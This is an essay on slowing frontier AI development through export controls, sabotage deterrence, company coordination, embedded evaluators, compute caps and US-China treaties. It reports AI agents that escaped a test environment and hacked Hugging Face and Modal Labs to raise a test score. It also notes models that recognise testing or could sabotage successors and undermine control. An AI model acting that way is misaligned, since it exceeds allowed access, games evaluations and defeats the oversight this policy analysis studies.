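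Distillation means training a model on a rival's outputs. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes Chinese companies using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts also credit the companies' efficiency. Distillation helps a company catch up much more than overtake, because it copies abilities that another model already has. A developer could prevent it by keeping its best model internal, but would give up revenue and outside scrutiny.

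Developers also lose part of their lead when they publish research or release open-weight models. Bostrom's 2017 paper explains why this could be dangerous near the end of a race. If everyone has the same algorithms, only chips and data separate the competitors, so more of them will be close to the frontier. A team that then spent six months installing and testing controls might lose the lead to a less careful one.

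Having more rivals also makes it more likely that at least one is reckless. If each rival independently has a 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three rivals and 88% with 20.

But openness also makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself, and it lets outsiders check a developer's safety work. Bostrom thinks these checks are especially valuable because developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, where they get clearer feedback. He favours sharing safety methods and being open about a project's goals, which can reassure rivals without helping them build a stronger system.

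He also suggests that a project could start open and close later, since early discoveries will have spread by the final stage anyway. But a promise to share means little if the developer can withdraw it when sharing starts to matter. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right, today's discoveries have little time to spread on their own before the final stage, so the case for early openness is much weaker than it was in 2017.

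Open-weight models are a special problem because developers can't recall them, and users can remove their safeguards. If the best ones trail the most advanced models by only four months, a deal between the leading American and Chinese companies would leave many others close behind. This may be changing somewhat, since Anthropic says Chinese companies increasingly keep their best models private.

### Export controls

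The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Anthropic wants tighter controls, arguing that compute is the most important ingredient of frontier AI and the one China lacks most. It cites an estimate that China's Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic thinks closing loopholes in the controls and curbing distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months.

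The export controls have large loopholes. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Chinese companies also rent American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which is legal because the controls cover sales but not remote use. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to extend the controls to remote use, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

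Critics say that controls push China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that China was already spending heavily on chips before the controls began, and still can't make enough good ones. Critics also say that scarcity forces Chinese companies to become more efficient. Bloomberg Intelligence thinks their leaner methods are closing the gap quickly, and DW reports that the controls led them to focus on cheaper, "good enough" open models. Anthropic answers that companies need chips to discover better algorithms. That is true of many discoveries, but the narrow gap in 2026 suggests that a large disadvantage in chips doesn't automatically give rivals a large lead in models.

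Anthropic has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check its figures but not to dismiss its argument. A bigger problem is that its goals for the lead conflict. It argues that a close race would pressure companies to skip safety tests, and that a large lead would give democracies time to set rules for AI. Yet in its favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing. A country that used a two-year lead to pause for two years would lose the military and economic advantage that the lead gave it.

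A growing lead might also alarm China. Anthropic thinks China will be more willing to cooperate on safety if it is in a weaker position. But China could instead decide that the United States is seeking permanent dominance, and take more risks to prevent it.

### Whether slowing American companies slows China

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced models and algorithms to steal. This is a reply to the usual objection that China would overtake the United States.

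In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that people should ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own chips, talent and data, and those that depend on the United States through distillation, smuggled chips or espionage.

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and its companies stop. If Chinese companies keep their current speed, they would catch up in seven months. If half their progress depends on newer American models and methods, they might take up to 14 months, though probably less, because they could still learn from American models already on the market. Nobody has measured well how much of their progress depends on American work. If China did catch up, it might find getting ahead much harder, because it would have to continue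 without American help.

Better security and limits on distillation would make the American lead last longer during a slowdown. They would also make China less dependent on American progress, so an American slowdown would do less to hold China back. American policymakers should still want these measures, because it is safer if China's progress is slow regardless of what the United States does than if it is slow only when the United States slows down.

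### Deterrence by sabotage

A country that is behind can also attack the leader's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state trying to build superintelligence alone endangers its rivals, because it could lose control of the system, which might kill everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate them. They conclude that rivals will sabotage the project, and that a state that expects this has little reason to start. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

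Their proposed ladder of responses starts with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Next come open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, followed by wider hostilities.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state could not protect its project for long. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Insiders could still betray the project, and rivals could attack the site during construction. The paper argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the AI powers, but that states should make it more stable by agreeing not to fortify data centres and by placing them far from cities.

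The threat works only if rivals notice the project in time. Suppose a state would gain three times as much from winning as it would lose from a wrecked project. The threat deters the state only if it thinks its rivals have more than a 75% chance of stopping the project. Rivals with an 80% chance of detecting the project in time and an 80% chance of then disabling it would stop it only 64% of the time.

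Hendrycks and colleagues think detection is fairly easy, since one unknown flaw in Slack or an iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Katzke and Futerman add that satellites could see the huge data centres a superintelligence project would need. But satellite images can't show whether a data centre is serving customers or training a dangerous model. If AI greatly accelerated AI research, the decisive stage could also be over within weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is breaking the rules.

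States also need to know what would provoke an attack. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and a state that tolerated last month's step has no obvious reason to attack over this month's. The ladder lists possible attacks but doesn't specify which AI developments would justify each one, and Hendrycks and colleagues admit that setting thresholds is one of the hard problems. AI research by AI, which they regard as a possible path to dominance, has already begun. If anyone has tried to sabotage it, they haven't prevented the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. Rivals may not feel threatened enough yet, but the acceleration is some evidence against the claim that deterrence already works.

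The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack, deterrence would depend entirely on missiles and be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop better cyberattacks so that they never need missiles. They note that training runs often fail unpredictably, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But a state could also mistake an ordinary failure for an attack and retaliate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces most of the world's advanced chips.

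MAIM is therefore more convincing as a warning to would-be monopolists than as a stable arrangement between states. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades either. They see it as a reason for states to accept inspections, which would make sabotage less necessary.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Those who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. They also assume that states understand this and act rationally to survive.

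If so, China would have good reason to attack an American project before it was finished, and might believe it could keep the conflict limited. The project would also be hard to control, because a decisive advantage requires capabilities to improve faster than anyone else can match. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge enough power to overthrow American democracy, which the race was supposed to protect.

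Secrecy doesn't help an American project, because China can steal enough to keep pace if it can spy on the project, and has more reason to attack if it can't. The project could avoid a serious risk of war if China didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It could also avoid that risk if China expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

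Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does. The table gives one state's payoffs, using their numbers. (Read in the usual way, their own table has the 0 and the 2 the wrong way round, which contradicts their description of the game.)

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

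If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above 1/9 (about 11%), so the two states wouldn't need much trust.

The result depends heavily on how much each state values winning alone. If that value were 9 instead of 2, each state would need to be more than 50% confident that the other wouldn't race. If it were 12, each would race whatever the other did, creating a prisoner's dilemma. A leader who expects to control the superintelligence personally may not see the concentration of power as a drawback.

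Katzke and Futerman show how a rational state could still choose to race. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China builds one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. Racing then carries a 10% risk and holding back a 20% risk, so the United States races. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10% would reverse the choice, as would a chance of more than about 11% that racing led to a disastrous war.

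The argument is strong against a government that wants to win a race for military dominance. It is weaker against the companies doing most of the work in 2026, which compete for customers and may never think of themselves as building a weapon. A government that accepted the argument would still have to restrain its own companies while they raced one another.

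## How companies could slow down together

Several American AI companies say they would slow down if their rivals did too. Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer that expects to slow down or pause if it can confirm that its closest rivals are doing the same. Such a promise doesn't require a company to act until its rivals do, so every company could make it sincerely and all of them could keep racing.

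Before slowing down, a company needs to know that its rivals are willing to do the same and that it would detect cheating in time. Suppose it is three months ahead of its closest rival and both agree to work at half speed. If the rival secretly continues at full speed, it gains half a month every month and catches up after six months. If they had agreed to stop completely, the rival would catch up after three, so a full stop needs more frequent checks than a partial slowdown. With monthly checks, a company working at half speed would lose about two weeks of its lead before it found out. A yearly audit would come too late under either agreement.

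Another problem is that someone has to go first. Governments often solve this by making a treaty take effect only once enough of them have joined. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for example, needed 11 ratifications from states accounting for at least two-thirds of consumption of the chemicals it restricted. AI companies could sign a pledge on similar terms, if competition law allowed it.

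### From the Hugging Face incident to the White House Accord

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents also got into Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, all to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The damage was small, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its model training. So a company will stop alone when its own systems are the immediate danger, but it is much harder to stop for a danger that may be a year away while competitors carry on.

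The same month, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers included Amodei, several other Anthropic co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They said that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They also said that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI progress.

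The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they promised nothing themselves. Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because the government was already intervening. Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. The statement was still useful because each company learned from it that senior people at the others had the same worry. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this "common knowledge" as a reason for signing, and said he wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

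On 12 September, Amodei published a plan with three steps. In the first, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law hindered this. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Under the plan, companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

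Amodei's rivals replied within hours, though none of them named a speed, a date or a penalty. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman went furthest, agreeing about pacing and saying of the evaluators that "we will do the same" (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

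On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the first joint document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. First, a company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not hack other systems. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. Fourth, a committee of independent directors should oversee everyone involved. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

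The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding", and none of its four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The outside auditor is the most useful part for pacing, since companies need someone to confirm what their rivals are doing, whatever they later agree to.

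### What companies have promised and what they have done

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei moved from voluntary coordination to law. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter article *AI*, summarises the essay's five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers could block a release or even internal training. Evaluators would work inside each company. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. It also could not train or deploy models above certain capability levels without matching gains in safety and security. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

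He also announced several steps that Anthropic was taking alone. He calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. The table compares the main promises with what had happened by early December 2026.

| Who promised | Promise | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September | Employee-like access for outside evaluators | METR started in October and published a partly redacted assessment in November |
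| OpenAI, September | The same access | Four organisations agreed to narrower pilots in November |
| Leaders of four companies, September | Support for a slower pace across the industry | No agreed limit |
| Six companies, September | Controls, internal checks, outside auditors and board oversight | Anthropic and OpenAI have brought in outside evaluators |
| Anthropic, November | A delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | The start has moved from November to January or later |
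| Anthropic, November | A 14-day wait before a new model helps build its successors | The rule applies to future models |
| Anthropic, November | More staff on safety and security | Dozens have moved from capability teams, and over 100 more are moving |

Anthropic's six-week delay is the clearest case of a leading company slowing down without waiting for the others. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, Anthropic is giving up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese companies. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

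However, six weeks is very little time for safety research. If safety work reduces the remaining risk at a continuous rate of 10% a year, six weeks lowers a 20% risk to 19.8%. Even at 100% a year, the risk only falls to 17.8%. Moving more than 100 people to safety work may well matter more, because they will still be doing it after the delay ends.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve. This protects the public from misuse, but it doesn't slow research inside the company. It could even make pacing harder, because rivals can't see how capable an unreleased model is, and Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain.

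Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, 11 days after the company raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record. One day's trading is weak evidence, and shareholders may have decided that a company able to wait must be well ahead. Still, the rise counts a little against the idea that investors would never tolerate a slowdown.

OpenAI's position is less clear. Altman has endorsed pacing and postponed the company's stock market listing, saying it has too much safety work to do. OpenAI has also published figures on its models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and so gives a rough idea of its capability. A pacing agreement would need a measure like this. But OpenAI's evaluator programme is narrower than the one Altman promised.

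### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers usually saw a model only when it was finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a misaligned model internally long before releasing it, and the model could sabotage its successor in that time. Many risks also depend on things testers can't learn from a finished model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

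Embedded evaluators work inside the company, where they can follow a model through training and talk to staff. Amodei compares them with the supervisors that regulators place in large banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the aim is for evaluators to understand the company's systems as well as the company does. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

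OpenAI announced its own version, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. Their access has agreed limits, but Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that they may tell the public what those limits are. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.

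NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) finds this much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and notes that OpenAI presents the pilots as meeting its obligations under the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's earlier pledge. He also thinks the partners are credible and the projects valuable, and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of it.

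The difference matters for pacing because an evaluator with a narrow task may learn a lot about a model's honesty but nothing about how fast the company is moving. METR's assessment of Anthropic did measure speed, but where Anthropic had redacted the evidence, METR could only list the omissions and say which conclusions depended on them.

Companies could get around this problem by using the same evaluator. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If its access at each were broad enough, it could tell one company whether the other was keeping a promise, without passing on any secrets. The companies would then have to trust METR, but not each other.

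Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report their findings, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it could lose money if it declared a popular model unsafe. Company auditing has had the same conflict of interest. Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's misleading accounts, earned about as much from consulting for Enron as from auditing it.

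Evaluators under contract also have less power than bank supervisors, who can order a bank to change. That power helps only if supervisors use it. Federal Reserve supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023 but, as the Fed later admitted, did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. Amodei's proposed law would let official testers block training, which is much more power than any company has given its evaluators so far.

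### A speed limit on self-improvement

The waiting period is the proposal aimed most directly at recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes later models more capable, although safety and security teams can use it. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. He says that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen the waiting period.

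During the wait, research continues with the previous model. If the new model would make research k times as fast as the old one, a wait of w days costs

w × (1 − 1/k)

days of progress at the new speed. When a new model makes research 20% faster, a 14-day wait costs a little over two days and a 90-day wait costs 15. When it makes research three times as fast, they cost about 9 and 60 days. The rule therefore hardly affects ordinary progress and slows a company down most when a new model is a big jump.

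The wait also limits how often a company can repeat the cycle of self-improvement. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 rounds a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. If each round made research 20% faster, 26 rounds would make it more than 100 times faster, while four would only about double its speed. Training takes time too, so no company could complete 26 rounds in a year today. A 14-day wait would therefore have almost no effect now and only a weak one in the runaway case it is meant to prevent, whereas a 90-day wait would make a real difference.

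However long the wait is, the rule needs careful definitions to work. A company could make many small improvements, each too small to trigger the wait. It could use a half-trained model for research before the wait begins. It could also describe capability research as safety research, which is easy when the same experiment serves both. Evaluators with broad access might notice these tricks, but outsiders almost certainly wouldn't.

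### Disclosing and reallocating computing power

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project propose limiting what companies do with their chips. They note that anything that slows AI development must either reduce an input, such as compute or labour, or make companies use their inputs less efficiently. A company could evade most rules meant to slow development by obeying them on some of its chips and hiding the rest, so nearly every pacing plan benefits from a trustworthy account of all the chips.

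Each company would first log every job that runs on its chips, recording who ran it, for how long, on which type of chip and whether the results fed into training. It would convert usage of different chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents. AI and human reviewers would then classify the jobs. Any work that improved capabilities at all would count as capabilities research, even if it also improved safety. The company would publish the totals, including idle chips, and an independent auditor would verify them.

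Companies would then move compute away from capabilities research. The table shows Larsen and Dean's illustration, with rounded shares.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Detecting misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They call this a rough estimate and are not very confident in any detail of the plan.

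The estimate of a one-year delay depends on how fast effective research compute grows. Lowering the share of compute for capabilities research from 64% to 15% divides the amount by about 4.3. But the cap limits only the share, so the amount grows again as companies buy more chips, and researchers also learn to get more from each chip. If those trends continue at a constant rate, the delay can't be longer than the time they take to make up for the cut. That is about 25 months if effective research compute doubles every year, 13 months if it doubles every six months, and six months if it doubles every three. One year is a reasonable estimate if progress is fast but not explosive. If the efficiency of experiments keeps doubling every three months, as it recently has in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the cap would have to be lower to achieve the same delay.

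The delay could last longer if slower research also slowed those improvements, as it probably would once AI does most of the research. It could be shorter if a company outside the scheme was close behind. Larsen and Dean think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that year to set up a more durable arrangement.

Reallocating compute lets companies keep earning money, which is a major advantage over pausing training. In the illustration, the compute for customers more than doubles. But companies could spend the money on more chips, which would weaken a cap on the share of compute used for capabilities. A limit on the total amount would be stronger but harder to agree on, because it would affect companies of different sizes very differently.

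Classifying the work is probably the weakest point. A company could cheat without hiding a data centre by persuading a reviewer that an experiment on training data was about safety. Counting every job with any effect on capabilities closes part of this gap, but it also puts useful alignment research under the cap. Larsen and Dean admit that there are many edge cases, but argue that the exact definition matters little as long as companies can't use the uncapped compute to improve capabilities much.

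### The antitrust obstacle

Laws against cartels are a serious problem for any agreement between companies to slow down. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and courts treat an agreement to limit output as illegal almost automatically. Executives can go to prison, and customers who lose money can sue for three times their losses.

A good motive may not protect companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Court held that the society could not justify its ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that defended a joint slowdown by saying that competition makes AI dangerous would be making an argument close to the one the Court rejected.

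Competition law also covers agreements about technology. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. That agreement made cars dirtier, while a pacing agreement would aim to make AI safer. A court might therefore treat them differently, but no company's lawyers would want to rely on that.

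Some options carry much less antitrust risk. A company can slow down by itself, as Anthropic has, and companies can jointly ask for a law that binds them all. They can probably also share safety tests. Using a common evaluator is more doubtful, because competitors can break the law by coordinating through a go-between. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but this doesn't stop private lawsuits, and only Congress could give companies full protection.

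The *Lawfare* article argues that uncertainty about these rules already discourages companies from working together on safety, and that policymakers could offer clearer protection. A narrow exemption seems better than a general one. Under Larsen and Dean's reallocation, for example, companies would jointly cut research and use more of their chips to serve paying customers, which a cartel might do for profit anyway. An exemption could cover only limits that a public body had approved, and exclude any agreement on prices or customers.

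### Who should decide, and how slow is slow enough

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of technology companies, says the companies shouldn't be setting the pace. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he doubts that the industry can police itself, because "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money", and he notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when it called for a slowdown. He wants regulation to change what companies gain from racing.

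This criticism fits the White House Accord well. It fits Amodei's November proposals less well, since they would give the government power to block training. Still, a company that writes the first draft of its own regulation can shape the later debate. The gap between the 14 days Anthropic has adopted and the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law also supports Karpf's point, because even the company that argues hardest for restraint will adopt only a small part of it alone.

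Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, objects in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that the aims of pacing remain undefined. How companies should slow down depends on the aim. If the purpose is to give alignment researchers time, companies should slow capabilities research and keep giving those researchers the newest models. If it is to let hospitals and schools adapt, companies should slow releases instead. If it is to prepare for talks with China, a short slowdown that others can easily check may be worth more than a longer one that they can't. An agreement without an aim also has no natural end, so companies could declare success whenever restraint began to hurt their business.

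Other critics think a slowdown by American companies would be far too short. Amodei accepts that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. The lead is perhaps four to nine months, so even the one-year delay Larsen and Dean hope for would use it up if Chinese companies kept their present speed. Lifland, who thinks many years are needed, therefore wants a domestic slowdown to lead to an agreement with China.

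People who oppose any slowdown draw the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. Sacks argues that restraint lets less careful adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that protect them from competitors. Anthropic's delay is a small, partial answer to the dare. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also disagreed with Amodei's September essay, according to Parekh.

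The best argument against slowing down is that people would die whom AI could have saved. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 62 million people die each year, and if AI would soon prevent one death in ten, a year's delay would lead to about 6 million more deaths. But the world has more than 8 billion people, so a slowdown that lowered the risk of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save more people than that, on average. A year used well could plausibly achieve this. If the delay only let a careless Chinese developer overtake a careful American one, however, the risk might not fall at all.

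## How governments could limit AI development by agreement

An agreement with China would let American companies slow down without losing their lead, as long as both countries kept to it. The countries are likely to comply only if each prefers mutual restraint to a race, can detect cheating before it gives the other an advantage, and can respond.

### When restraint is stable

Whether a government prefers restraint depends largely on how dangerous it thinks a race would be. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 6, winning a race alone at 10, a race between both states at 4, holding back while its rival races at 1, and a catastrophe that kills everyone at 0. The table shows one state's average payoffs if any race, by one state or both, carries the same chance of catastrophe.

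| What happens | 10% chance of catastrophe | 50% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| This state races alone | 9 | 5 |
| Both race | 3.6 | 2 |
| Only the rival races | 0.9 | 0.5 |

When the risk is 10%, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 3.6 each, when they could have had 6 each by holding back. When the risk is 50%, a state does better by racing only if its rival also races. Both will hold back if each is at least 60% confident that the other will. At a risk of 70%, they need to be only about 23% confident.

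With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma ends once the risk passes 40%. This threshold falls quickly if leaders think extinction is much worse than losing the race. If they value a catastrophe at −10 instead of 0, the dilemma ends at 20%, and at −90 it ends at 4%. Leaders can therefore have good reason to want an agreement even if they think a catastrophe is unlikely.

Checks can make restraint stable even in the first column, where each state is tempted to race. Suppose a state caught cheating ends up in a race with its rival. A cheating state gets 9 if it escapes detection and 3.6 if it doesn't, so it gains by cheating only if the chance of getting caught is below about 56%. The threat to resume racing is believable because the rival would rather race than hold back alone.

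The checks also have to work quickly. If a cheater needs two years to build a dangerous system, and its rival has a 10% chance of discovering the project each month, the rival has about a 92% chance of catching it in time. If the cheater needs only three months, the chance falls to 27%. Arms-control experts call the time a cheater needs its breakout time. Much of the detail in AI treaty proposals is meant to lengthen it.

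### A ban with no end date

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turned the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want into a full draft treaty. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book has a similar text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Both texts define superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

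Nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition, so the MIRI draft limits the computing used in training. It prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Developers could add at most 10²³ operations of further training to older models. The treaty's technical staff could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

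Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) into a declared, monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. A cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small unmonitored cluster could break the main limit only very slowly. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and countries outside the treaty would normally get none.

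The draft also bans research into more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and better AI chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach such research. This ban is the most controversial part of the draft, but a limit on computing would not stay effective for long without it. The number of operations needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold each year. After five more years at that rate, 16 chips could do what takes nearly 3,900 today.

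The United States and China would run the treaty through a council in which each has a veto. Members would first respond to violations with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could use cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres, including those of countries that never joined. This resembles deterrence by sabotage, except that members would agree in advance on what justifies an attack and promise not to retaliate.

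The treaty has no end date. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues suggest that development might resume once alignment researchers have years of success behind them and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored development project. They think this could take decades.

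The clause on surprise inspections seems badly designed because each one needs the consent of every council member, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself. Surprise inspections are harder to block under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where they go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop them. Even so, no country requested a surprise inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

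The draft treaty may also be out of date. It mainly limits training because the models of 2025 could do little to advance AI research. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could do much of that research, a treaty would also have to control how people use them. AI now does a growing share of research at the leading laboratories, so inspectors would have to check what people ask existing models to do. This is much harder and more intrusive than checking whether anyone is training a new one.

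### A slowdown that ends in superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a different agreement, called Plan A. In this year-by-year scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* also describes four alternatives, including Plan S, a global moratorium like the one in the MIRI draft. In an online discussion, a member of the project said that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

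The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains its terms in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move these to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can see what the other country is doing. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres must register and accept inspections. Alexander adds in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the chips would eventually carry software that lets either country stop them.

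Plan A limits capability directly. Companies continue to train and sell models below a ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, when AI matches the most brilliant humans, the two countries stop raising it. They then use these systems for alignment research, in data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Superintelligence comes only after researchers are confident they can align it. The scenario puts this in 2040, but Alexander says people should be willing to wait until 2100 if necessary.

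Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* explains that Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" to enforce the deal. This is a form of deterrence by sabotage in which each side can destroy the other's chips.

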